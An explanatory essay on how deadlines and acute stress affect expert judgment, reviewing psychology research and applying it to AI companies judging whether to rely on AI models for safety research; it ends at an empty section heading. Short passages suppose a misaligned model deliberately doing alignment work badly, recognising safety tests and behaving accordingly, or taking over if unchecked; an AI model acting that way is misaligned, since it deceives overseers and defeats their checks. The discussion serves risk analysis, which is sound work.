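# Time pressure, acute stress and expert judgment in high-stakes decisions

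## What time pressure and acute stress are, and the decision AI companies expect to face

Time pressure is having, or feeling that one has, less time than a task needs. Acute stress is a bodily and mental response to a threat or demand that lasts minutes to a few hours. Surgeons, pilots, fire commanders and government ministers handling emergencies routinely face both, and psychologists disagree about how they affect expert judgment. The disagreement matters for AI companies, which expect to have to decide whether to trust an AI system with research into making later AI systems safe, and may have only months to decide.

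### Deadlines, hurry, stress and stakes

In everyday use, "pressure" can mean a deadline, the feeling of being rushed, acute stress or high stakes, but a person can have any of these without the others. Someone doing a crossword against a kitchen timer has a deadline but nothing at stake. A pension trustee may take a year to choose an investment policy, even though the stakes are high. A guest giving a wedding toast may have the pounding heart of acute stress without having a decision to make, and many people feel rushed even on a free afternoon.

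Having a deadline is different from feeling rushed, which comes from comparing the time one needs with the time one has. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello make this distinction in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, and they compare ratio, difference and relative difference models of how the feeling arises. These models can make different predictions. If one person needs two hours and has one, and another needs twenty and has nineteen, both are an hour short. They should feel equally rushed if the feeling depends on the difference, but the first should feel far more rushed if it depends on the ratio.

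People also respond differently to the same deadline. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) cites earlier work in which people who habitually look for the best option felt more time pressure than people who take the first satisfactory one. Maule and Summers also surveyed 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers or directors, about a recent decision they had made under time pressure. Some saw the pressure as a challenge that helped the decision, others as a hindrance that harmed it, and both pleasant and unpleasant feelings could increase. These recollections are weak evidence of how good the decisions were, but better evidence that how people feel can't be predicted from the deadline alone.

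*Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a review of drug studies, gives the common definition of acute stress as a reaction to a threat or demand that exceeds what the person believes they can cope with. Stress therefore depends on the person's appraisal of the situation, so one colleague can be stressed while another in the same room is not. High stakes mean only that the result matters a great deal.

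### The stress response, minute by minute

*Learning and memory under stress* (Vogel and Schwabe, 2016) describes two bodily systems that produce most of the stress response. One, the autonomic nervous system, reacts within seconds. The adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline, and a small cluster of cells in the brainstem releases noradrenaline into the brain. These chemicals prepare the body to fight or flee, and they quickly change how brain regions involved in memory, fear and planning work.

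The second system works through a chain of hormones. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which signals the outer layer of the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol raises blood sugar, making more energy available. Vogel and Schwabe report that cortisol peaks about 20 to 30 minutes after the stressor begins. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, pooled 208 laboratory studies and found the highest levels 21 to 40 minutes after onset. On average, cortisol had returned to its starting level 41 to 60 minutes after the stressor ended. Cortisol also has slower effects, which it produces by changing gene activity in brain cells. These appear about 60 to 90 minutes after onset, when cortisol levels may already be falling.

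A person ten minutes into a stressful event is in a different state from the same person an hour and a half later. *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) divides the response into two phases. In roughly the first 15 minutes, vigilance rises, attention fixes on whatever stands out, and people and animals rely more on simple or habitual strategies and less on higher thinking. After more than an hour, reasoning becomes more flexible and goal-directed. The evidence comes mainly from male laboratory animals, though the paper cites human behavioural and brain-imaging studies with a similar pattern. Memory also depends on timing. According to Vogel and Schwabe, recall during the stressful event holds up or even improves, while recall more than 20 minutes afterwards, when cortisol is raised, tends to suffer.

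So an experiment that tests people at a single moment measures only part of the response. The time course also means that three months of long hours in an office is not acute stress, though one bad meeting in those months may well set off the response.

### How laboratories produce stress and measure it

Researchers who study acute stress need a safe, standard way to induce it. The most common psychological method is the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*, value it because it reliably creates social-evaluative threat, the prospect that others will judge one badly. In a typical version, described in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, participants prepare for five minutes, speak for five minutes on why they suit their favourite job, and then count backwards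 from 2043 in steps of 17 for five minutes. A camera runs throughout, and two committee members in laboratory coats watch without giving any encouragement. About 80 per cent of adults show a stress response, according to *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry*. The test is a clear case of acute stress without high stakes, because no real job is on offer.

The cold pressor test is cruder. Participants put a hand or forearm into water at 0 to 10°C and keep it there for as long as they can bear, up to a few minutes. Pain researchers have used the method since the 1930s (*Exploring the Use of Thermal Infrared Imaging in Human Stress Research*). In a later variant, participants are also watched. In *Does acute stress influence the Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer effect?*, the stressed group held a hand in ice water for up to three minutes in front of a camera, after being told that the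 experimenters would analyse their facial expressions. The control group used lukewarm water and had no camera.

Different studies measure different things on different scales, so researchers convert each result into an effect size. The usual one, written *d*, is a difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average in one condition − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

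If cortisol averages 10 units before a task and 12 after it, with a standard deviation of 4, then *d* is 0.5. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large. A meta-analysis gathers the effect sizes from many studies, averages them, and asks which features of the studies go with larger effects. Dickerson and Kemeny found an overall *d* of 0.31 for cortisol, but the average hid a wide spread:

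| What participants did | Studies | Effect on cortisol (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched or listened passively | 21 | −0.07 | −0.36 to 0.22 |
| Performed a task | 24 | −0.08 | −0.27 to 0.12 |
| Performed a task they could not control | 69 | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.55 |
| Performed a task while others could judge them | 43 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Performed a task with both features | 51 | 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.14 |

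Cortisol rose a great deal when people were judged by others during a task they could not succeed at (*d* = 0.92), but effort alone did not raise it. If readings follow a bell curve, the average reading after such a task was higher than about 82 per cent of the readings before it. Cortisol also took longer to recover after these tasks and was still elevated 41 to 60 minutes after they ended.

Dickerson and Kemeny treated time limits as one way of making a task uncontrollable, and uncontrollable tasks did raise cortisol. But in two of the experiments they reviewed, both by Andrew Steptoe and colleagues, time pressure made little or no difference. In one, with 20 people, the effect on cortisol was *d* = 0.11 with time pressure and 0.01 without it; in the other, with 66 people, it was −0.06 either way. Two modest experiments cannot settle the question, but they give little reason to assume that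 time pressure alone raises cortisol.

Hormones also don't track feelings closely. Sixty-nine of the pooled studies asked participants how they felt, and participants reported no more distress from tasks that exposed them to judgment than from tasks that did not, although the former produced more cortisol. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites a review in which only about a quarter of studies using the Trier test found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress. An expert may therefore feel calm with raised cortisol or dreadful without it. In the meta-analysis, uncontrollability, social judgment and the time of day together explained only 32 per cent of the variation between studies. A rise in cortisol also doesn't show whether an expert's judgment has suffered, so someone has to score the judgment itself.

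### What makes a judgment better or worse

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that turn out right. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated doctor is "80 per cent sure" of each of a hundred diagnoses, about eighty of them are right. When two doctors are equally accurate but only one knows which of her answers are likely to be wrong, her answers are more useful because she knows when to order another test.

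The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, including any harm from delay. A doctor who treats suspected sepsis at once, without waiting for laboratory results, will treat some patients who did not need it. Her diagnoses are less accurate than they would have been after a day's wait, but her patients may do better. A claim that pressure makes judgment worse can therefore be true by one measure and false by another. A single outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of a choice, since reckless choices sometimes succeed.

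### Crunch time

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In a podcast interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed how companies plan to do that work once their systems become very capable. Cotra was then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Wilbin's summary of the conversation says it was recorded in October 2025 and that she now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. Based on their public statements, Cotra thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to give AI a growing part in making later AI safe, though some are more explicit than others about when.

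Crunch time is the expected period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research and can also do much of this safety work. Cotra hopes that early systems will help to align and control the next generation, which will then help with the one after. The plan requires a period when AI is capable enough to change safety research but not yet too powerful to control. She thinks this period has to last at least six months to a year without any special effort to slow down, and that by default AI might go from automating AI research to uncontrollable superintelligence in about 12 months. If that took only days or weeks, there would be no time to use the AI systems' help.

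These durations are contested forecasts. Cotra reports that people who expect slower change point to about 150 years of steady growth, at around 2 per cent a year in the leading economies, through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. If they are right, companies may have many years to examine each system. Much of the time pressure on companies also comes from competitors, unlike the pressure on a surgeon with a bleeding patient. If one company slowed down alone, a rival might catch up, but companies and governments could gain time by acting together. Cotra would like the transition to take ten or twenty years.

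Within the window, a company has to decide how far to rely on what its models produce. Cotra argues that checking everything slows the work to human speed, but that if people stop checking, they may give a misaligned system the means to take over. A misaligned model would have reason to do alignment research badly, so even its help with that research needs checking. The company would base its trust on its alignment evidence: test results, internal analyses, incident reports and arguments about whether the system pursues the intended goals.

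The decision is whether this evidence justifies relying on a given model for alignment research. Let *p* be the probability that the model is trustworthy, *B* the benefit of relying on it if it is, and *L* the loss if it is not. Relying on it has positive expected value only when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*). If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, *p* must exceed 99 per cent. Reviewers who say "99.5 per cent" but are right only 95 per cent of the time when they say it would approve a model that they ought to refuse. A company can also wait, though waiting has its own drawbacks, or trust a model with some tasks and not others. But the example shows that when the required probability is this high, a few points of overconfidence can reverse the decision.

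Cotra expects competitive pressure to lead companies to put too little of their AI labour into safety, perhaps 100 of every 100,000 human-equivalents, and she thinks the plan is more likely to fail this way than through misreading the evidence. Someone would still have to judge the models that do the safety work, with very high stakes and probably a deadline. Psychologists' findings support three views of how well experts judge in such conditions. One is that pressure degrades judgment, because people with too little time or too much fear consider less and settle too soon. Another is that experienced people decide well at speed, because they recognise the kind of situation and know what usually works. A third is that the effect depends on appraisal, so the same demand improves the judgment of people who believe they can meet it and impairs the judgment of people who believe they can't.

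## The case that deadlines make judgment worse

A deadline can harm judgment by stopping people before they have seen enough evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its measurement in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. Later researchers found the same trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. Experts are probably subject to it too, but how much accuracy they lose depends on the problem.

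### How stopping early costs accuracy

The standard explanation is a model in which a person collects noisy evidence until it favours one of two answers strongly enough. Evidence for the right answer raises a running total that starts at zero, and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. The person answers when the total reaches an upper threshold, +*a*, or a lower one, −*a*. The total rises at an average rate *v*, called the drift, which is high when the evidence is clear or the person is good at reading it. Random noise of size *s* also moves the total up and down, so it sometimes reaches the wrong threshold.

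Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give formulas for how often the person is right and how long the decision takes:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The formula for time follows from the one for accuracy. The total finishes at +*a* when the person is right and at −*a* when they are wrong, so its average finishing point is *a* times the difference between the probabilities of being right and being wrong. Dividing that by the drift gives the average time.

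Suppose *v* and *s* are both 1. A person with thresholds at 1 is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. If a deadline makes them lower their thresholds to 0.5, their average time falls to 0.23 units and their accuracy to 73 per cent. Their odds of being right drop from about 7.4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, because halving the thresholds reduces the odds to their square root.

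How much accuracy they lose depends on the drift:

| Evidence | Drift (*v*) | Accuracy, thresholds at 1 | Accuracy, thresholds at 0.5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 0.1 | 55.0% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| Very clear | 3 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.5 |

A deadline does the most harm when the evidence is informative but takes time to add up. If the evidence is very clear, a quick look is nearly enough, and if it is very weak, a longer look would hardly have helped. So for a company judging alignment evidence, an extra month helps much only if it brings tests that can distinguish a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one.

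In experiments, people make more mistakes when told to answer quickly. In a visual motion task in *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, people were right 98 per cent of the time and took 593 milliseconds on average when the instructions stressed accuracy. When the instructions stressed speed, they were right 90 per cent of the time and took 498 milliseconds. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* used people's answers to estimate their thresholds, meaning how much evidence they needed before deciding, and found that instructions to be quick roughly halved them, from 0.17 to 0.08.

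Time pressure may also make people worse at interpreting the evidence they collect. *Vision for the blind* cites several studies in which an emphasis on speed lowered the drift. With the lower thresholds in the example, a fall in drift from 1 to 0.8 would reduce accuracy from 73 per cent to 69. But *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found lower thresholds together with faster accumulation of evidence, so hurried people may sometimes concentrate harder. The fall in thresholds is better established than any change in drift.

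A rival explanation is that hurried people simply guess more often. Heitz describes an experiment by Swensson that supports this for easy tasks, where people either guessed or answered carefully. But in a harder task, accuracy still varied with time among answers that did not look like guesses.

Lowering the threshold can be reasonable. Bogacz and colleagues show that when errors and delays are both penalized, one threshold yields the most reward per unit of time, and Heitz reports that people come close to it. A hurried person can therefore be less accurate and still choose sensibly, as when a doctor treats suspected sepsis before the laboratory results arrive. It is more worrying when people lower their thresholds for reasons unrelated to the consequences of an error. In a competitive task in *The dynamics of competition and decision-making*, people required less evidence as time ran out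 and when they were behind their opponent, and being behind had a larger effect when less time remained. If executives behave the same way, a company behind its rivals would accept weaker evidence of alignment than the leader would, even though a misaligned model would be equally dangerous at either company.

### Three ways of coping with too little time

Most expert decisions involve several options and several kinds of information, so people have to choose what to look at as well as when to stop. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) studied how people do this in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*. Sixteen Duke University students each made 40 choices among sets of four gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99, knowing that they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money. Boxes on a screen hid the probabilities and payoffs, and each box opened only while the cursor was on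 it, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. The students had unlimited time for half the choices and 15 seconds for each of the others. People in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds per choice.

The students adapted to the deadline in three ways:

- They worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67.
- They used less information, opening about 17 boxes instead of 35, and gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome (40 per cent, up from 37).
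- They shifted towards a different decision rule. Instead of examining one gamble at a time, they more often compared all the gambles on a single outcome.

The shift in decision rule was small, and one of its two measures fell just short of statistical significance. Another ten students, who had 25 seconds for each choice, also worked faster, but there was only weak evidence that they focused on the most important information and none that they changed their decision rule. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then drop information, and change the rule only when the pressure is extreme. This order is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups.

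Changing the rule can reverse the answer. Suppose a company is choosing between two AI models for safety research. It scores each from 0 to 1 on three cues and gives the cues different weights:

| Cue | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Internal analyses | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Incident record | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.55** | **0.80** |

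A hurried reviewer who looks only at the top cue, behavioural tests, picks model A, which does slightly better on them. A reviewer who multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results picks model B, which has a much higher total.

Judging by the top cue is a heuristic that works well when one cue matters far more than the others. If the weights were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, model A would also win on the weighted sum, by 0.83 to 0.80. Payne and colleagues tested this by simulating ten decision rules on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. They counted mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and scored accuracy from 0 for a random pick to 1 for the full weighted sum with unlimited steps. When the weights were very unequal, the top-cue rule scored 0.90 with about 40 per cent of the steps the full weighted sum needed. When the weights were similar, it scored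 a little under 0.70.

A limit of 50 steps changed which rule was best. The full weighted sum now averaged only 0.23 across the four kinds of problem, because it examined the first options thoroughly and ran out of steps before reaching the rest. A rule that eliminated every option below a minimum standard on the most important cue, then on the next cue, and so on, averaged 0.56. Someone with very little time would therefore do better to look quickly at every option, even though a careful method would be better with more time. But 0.56 is well below 1, so the deadline led to worse choices even for a decision-maker who adapted well.

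The students also did worse under the deadline at first, but practice removed the effect. On a similar scale, their accuracy over the first half of the choices was 0.63 without a deadline and 0.33 with one. In the second half it was 0.61 without and 0.63 with. This is encouraging for people who make the same kind of decision repeatedly, though students choosing gambles for small sums differ greatly from professionals working to real deadlines. It is less encouraging for a company deciding whether to rely on a new kind of AI system, because the company may get no chance to practice.

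Time pressure can also arise without a deadline when delay is costly, as when a company loses ground to competitors while it decides. In *When time is money*, people generally adapted to this kind of pressure too, but their expected payoffs were lower when their goal was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort. Presumably they kept using thorough methods while the delay reduced their payoffs.

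### Bad news and first impressions

Hurried people tend to focus on the information they consider most important, and in two early studies this was often negative information. In *The harassed decision maker* (1974), Peter Wright found that people gave more weight to unfavourable evidence when they had little time. Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) asked people to choose between gambles and found that under severe time pressure they looked more at the possible losses and took fewer risks. Payne and colleagues report that Ben Zur and Breznitz thought someone with too much information and too little time might do best to select the important information and speed up somewhat.

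This habit might be useful in a safety decision, since a reviewer who dwells on one alarming test result is less likely to approve a dangerous model. But the same habit could make approval more likely if the reviewer dwells instead on the risk of falling behind a rival.

Time pressure also seems to give more influence to whatever people learn first. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They predicted that time pressure would strengthen primacy (early information about a person counts for more than later information), anchoring (estimates stay close to a number people have already seen) and ethnic stereotyping. They also predicted that these effects would weaken when people feared that others would evaluate their judgment and find it wrong. *The Freezing and Unfreezing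 of Impressional Primacy* later tested the primacy predictions in three more experiments, which strongly confirmed the hypotheses and supported the earlier findings.

The evidence-accumulation model offers one reason why first impressions might matter more under a deadline. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who already favours one answer starts with the running total closer to that answer's threshold. Suppose *v* and *s* are 1 again, and a misleading first impression starts the total at −0.25 instead of zero. With thresholds at 1, accuracy falls from 88 to 79 per cent. With thresholds at 0.5, it falls from 73 to 46 per cent, which is worse than chance, because the hurried person stops before later evidence can make up for the bad start.

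Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, also propose a motive, the need for closure, which is a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances such as time pressure can increase it in anyone. It leads people to seize on an answer as soon as they can and then freeze on it, holding on to it for as long as possible and paying less attention to evidence against it. Seizing can lead to premature closure, and threat may do so too.

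Freezing matters most if the deadline is later extended. Reviewers who had only stopped too early could use an extra month to collect more evidence and correct their mistake, but those who have frozen on an answer may spend the month defending it.

Expecting to justify a judgment might improve it, but perhaps not under time pressure. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that time pressure would affect people who feared evaluation more than people who did not. This would make sense if people who fear a mistake think longer when they have time, while people with nothing to fear decide early anyway. An outside panel that will check a company's decision may therefore do more good if the company's reviewers also have enough time to think more carefully in response.

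### Where a deadline made no difference, or helped

Hurried people are not always less accurate. In two experiments in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people learned from experience to predict which outcome would follow a cue. Each experiment had two cues, which gave four comparisons. Time pressure improved performance in one, worsened it in another, and in the other two changed what people predicted but not how well they did.

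Less time can improve a prediction because people with plenty of time often predict badly. Suppose one outcome follows a cue 70 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicts that outcome will be right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who tries to match the pattern, by predicting that outcome 70 per cent of the time and the other outcome 30 per cent of the time, will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Anything that pushes people who do this towards always choosing the likelier outcome will help them, even if their reasoning is crude. In these experiments people seem to have picked the outcome that matched the cue, which helps only when that outcome is also the likelier one.

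The evidence on risk-taking is just as mixed. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) pooled four decades of research. Time pressure increased people's preference for risk in 38.5 per cent of the effects and reduced it in 61.5 per cent. The analysis covered 213 effects from 83 papers, according to a summary of the same title by Consumer Researcher.

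*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* reports that much of this disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. Time pressure led to more risk-taking in studies that compared a deadline with no deadline than in studies that compared a tight deadline with a looser one. It also led to more risk-taking when people had learned about the risks from experience than when they had read a description of them, and more when the choice was about gains than when it was about losses. The two experiments in *Tempus Fugit* show a similar difference between gains and losses. Time pressure made people more cautious when they could only lose, but had no effect on their attitudes to risk when they could only gain.

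A change in risk-taking does not necessarily make decisions worse, because caution helps in some situations and not in others. It may not even mean that people's appetite for risk has changed. Someone who picks the safe option 90 per cent of the time when unhurried might pick it only 70 per cent of the time in a rush, just because they make more mistakes.

Reviewers at an AI company would know about the worst outcomes from descriptions and would think of them as losses. In the pooled studies, both of these conditions were associated with more caution under time pressure. This is some reason to doubt that a deadline alone would make the reviewers reckless, although the studies' gambles and purchases are very different from decisions about AI. The average may also not hold for every reviewer. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues found in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2018) that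 people vary in how well they cope with time pressure when they make risky decisions.

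## The case that threat narrows attention and ends the search too early

People who expect something painful or humiliating may settle on an answer too early even when they have plenty of time. Psychologists have proposed that acute stress makes people notice less, hold less in mind and fall back on habit, and any of these could make them stop considering alternatives too soon. Experiments support parts of this account, but the average effects are small, and on some tasks people under stress do as well as unstressed people or better.

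### Losing cues from the edges inwards

In *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, Easterbrook (1959) proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. The person first stops using peripheral cues, which matter only occasionally or in part, and keeps using the central ones. This helps at first because many peripheral cues are distractions. But if arousal keeps rising, the person also stops using cues that the task requires, and performance gets worse.

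The level of arousal at which performance starts to fall depends on how many cues the task needs. Suppose someone notices ten cues when calm, six when tense and three when frightened, and always drops the least central first. A task that needs only the two most central cues gets easier at each step, because there are fewer other cues to distract from them. A task that needs the five most central cues also gets easier when the person is tense, but a frightened person misses two of them. The hypothesis therefore predicts that complicated judgments will suffer at levels of arousal that still help with simple ones.

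Textbooks often present a similar idea as the Yerkes-Dodson law. They draw it as an upside-down U, in which performance rises with arousal to a peak and then falls, and the peak comes earlier for harder tasks. The experiment Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908 was much narrower. They trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but when the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with a shock of intermediate strength.

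The upside-down U appeared only in the harder versions of the task, and each condition had only a handful of mice. Yerkes and Dodson measured how quickly the mice formed a habit, not how well they did something they already knew, and they did not measure arousal. Later psychologists replaced the shock with arousal, anxiety or stress, and learning with performance of any kind. The resulting law is hard to test unless someone works out beforehand where the peak should be, because any improvement under stress can be explained by saying people were below the peak, and any decline by saying they were above it. Without knowing where the peak is, a company cannot use the curve to decide how much pressure is too much.

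Easterbrook's hypothesis is easier to test, because it concerns which cues people stop using. In Kim and Anderson's *Threat Reduces Value-Driven but Not Salience-Driven Attentional Capture* (2020), the threat of electric shock made people less distracted by things they had learned to associate with a reward, which tend to catch the eye even when they no longer matter. The threat did not reduce distraction by things that simply stood out. This result fits Easterbrook's idea only in part, and suggests that a frightened person may still be drawn to the most vivid piece of evidence, whether or not it is the most informative.

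### Answering before seeing every option

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stress makes people stop searching too soon. In the experiment, 101 undergraduates aged 20 to 40 solved multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit. They called up the possible answers one at a time, so Keinan could tell which ones they had looked at and in what order. One group was threatened with electric shocks they believed they could control, a second was threatened with shocks they believed they could not control, and a third was not threatened.

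Keinan measured premature closure by whether students answered before looking at every option, and unsystematic scanning by whether they jumped around among the options instead of working through them in order. Both threatened groups did more of each than the unthreatened group, and whether they thought they could control the shocks made no difference. How students scanned the options was also related to whether they got the problems right.

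If the right answer is equally likely to be any of six options, someone who always stops after four will miss it a third of the time. This result differs from the findings on deadlines because Keinan's students had no time limit and could have read everything, whereas the students in Payne and colleagues' experiment had to leave information unread.

Skipping options can be reasonable, because someone who recognises the right answer doesn't need to read the rest, and an expert will recognise it more often than a student. Keinan's problems also came with a complete list of answers. When an AI model does well on a safety test, reviewers have to think of the possible explanations themselves, including that the model recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Keinan's experiment didn't measure whether stress also makes people think of fewer explanations, which may matter more.

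### Holding less in mind

Careful comparison depends on a few basic mental abilities that psychologists call executive functions. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants to find out how stress affects three of them:

| Ability | What it involves | Studies | People | Effect of acute stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
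| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and updating it | 34 | 1,353 | Worse (*g* = −0.20) |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between rules or ways of thinking | 6 | 280 | Worse |
| Inhibition | Ignoring distractions, or holding back an automatic response | 21 | 1,085 | Worse at ignoring distractions, better at holding back responses |

Here *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples. A value of −0.20 means the average stressed person did about as well as someone at the 42nd percentile of the unstressed group. The effect depended on how much people had to remember. It was −0.30 when the memory load was high and −0.05, which could easily be chance, when it was not. Stress would therefore do more harm to a reviewer who has to compare several conflicting test results in their head than to one who has them laid out on a page.

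The average may understate the effect. Shields and colleagues scored each study on how well it excluded things that could distort the results, such as medication, smoking and tiring tasks beforehand, and the better-controlled studies found more harm to working memory. The researchers also found more harm when the delay between the start of the stress and the memory test was longer. They had expected the reverse, because people given cortisol as a drug do better on such tests after about an hour. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the two-phase account of Krugers and Joëls, in which thinking becomes more flexible after more than an hour.

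The results for the other two abilities are less certain. Only six studies measured flexibility, and a later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found that stress briefly improved it. The result for inhibition depends on how researchers classify the tests. Dang (2017) argued in a commentary that the meta-analysis had put many of them in the wrong category, so its conclusion might be misleading. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research and that the literature gave little support to Dang's alternative.

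A small loss of memory need not lead to a bad decision, since people can compensate by paying closer attention or writing things down. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand studied decisions directly in *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* (2016), a meta-analysis of 32 datasets from 1,829 people. Stressed people's choices were, on average, slightly more disadvantageous, more reward-seeking and riskier (*d* = 0.17). The effect was larger in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy (0.26), and close to zero in other tasks (0.01). It appeared with psychological stressors such as public speaking (0.19), but not reliably with physical ones such as ice water (0.09). The size of the hormonal response, the time since the stress began, age and gender did not significantly change the effect.

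### From deliberation to habit

Stress may also shift people from goal-directed choices, which they make because they want the result, to habitual ones, which they make because they have made them before. To tell the two apart, researchers make the result less attractive and see whether people's choices change. In 2009, Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf taught people which choices led to a chocolate drink and which to orange juice, and then let them eat their fill of one of the two flavours. Afterwards, unstressed people chose that flavour less often, while stressed people chose it as often as before.

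The usual explanation is that stress hormones disrupt the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning, and leave older, simpler systems to control behaviour. Silston et al. (2023) make the related suggestion that the brain circuits people use for defence restrict their access to flexible mental maps, citing studies in which people who faced electric shocks navigated less efficiently. In 2016 Zsofia Margittai and colleagues reported that giving people cortisol moved them from deliberative towards intuitive thinking. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Intuition suggests that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5.

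The shift to habit may be less reliable than these studies suggest. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, mention a recent replication that found no increase in habitual behaviour after acute stress. The evidence that stress interferes with learning is better. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Acute Stress on Learning*, Steiner (2025) pooled 30 studies and found a small to medium impairment, which was greater when the stress came before learning than during it.

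Falling back on habit does little harm if the habit suits the situation. A pilot who has practised an engine failure a hundred times should probably do what they did in training. But when a researcher has learned to trust one generation of AI models, the next may behave well on the same tests for different reasons. The researcher then needs to notice that the old habit no longer applies, and stress seems to make that harder.

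### Stress with the clock running

In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski of the University of Melbourne tested 42 people, mostly students, on decisions that had objectively right answers. Participants took the Trier Social Stress Test on one day and a mild version with no audience on another. After each test, they attempted 72 packing problems. Each problem showed eight items, each with a weight and a value, and participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They earned A$0.70 for each correct answer.

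The researchers controlled how hard the problems were by changing how close the target was to the best attainable value:

difficulty measure = |target value − best attainable value| ÷ total value of all items

Smaller numbers mean harder problems. If the items are worth $200 in total and the best attainable value is $150, a target of $130 gives 0.10, which counted as easy, and a target of $144 gives 0.03, which counted as hard. People got about 90 per cent of the easy problems right and 69 per cent of the hard ones.

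The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose. A cortisol response one standard deviation larger was associated with a fall in accuracy of 1.7 percentage points, on easy and hard problems alike. The researchers then noticed that people had used all 40 seconds on about a third of the problems, and analysed these separately. The fall was 4.5 points on these problems and 0.7 points on the rest, though the smaller fall could be chance. The worst results came when stressed people ran out of time on a problem that had a solution. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026), an article by the researchers, reports that accuracy in these cases dropped from 83 to 57 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

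The experiment does not establish that stress is harmless without a deadline. Everyone worked under the same 40-second limit, and the "time pressure" problems were those on which a person used all of it. People presumably ran out of time on the problems they found hardest, so stress may impair performance when people are stuck, whether or not they have a deadline. The researchers had not planned this analysis or registered the study in advance, and they describe the finding as exploratory. They wrote that they were running further studies to replicate it.

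The details also fit poorly with the idea that stress narrows attention and ends the search early. Stressed people ran out of time slightly more often, so they were not rushing to finish. Eye-tracking suggested that they looked at more of the items, perhaps for less time at each look, which would make their search shallow rather than narrow.

When stressed people ran out of time, they also became more likely to answer that no combination would work. Doroc and colleagues call this pessimism, but it could equally come from people assuming that no solution existed because they hadn't found one. The difference matters in a safety review, where people search for flaws, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake will approve the model.

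In another unplanned analysis, stress seemed to do the most harm to people who had scored above average on the unstressed day. Some of them had probably just had a good day, and their scores would have dropped the next time anyway, so the result doesn't show that stress is worst for the most able.

### Taking in bad news

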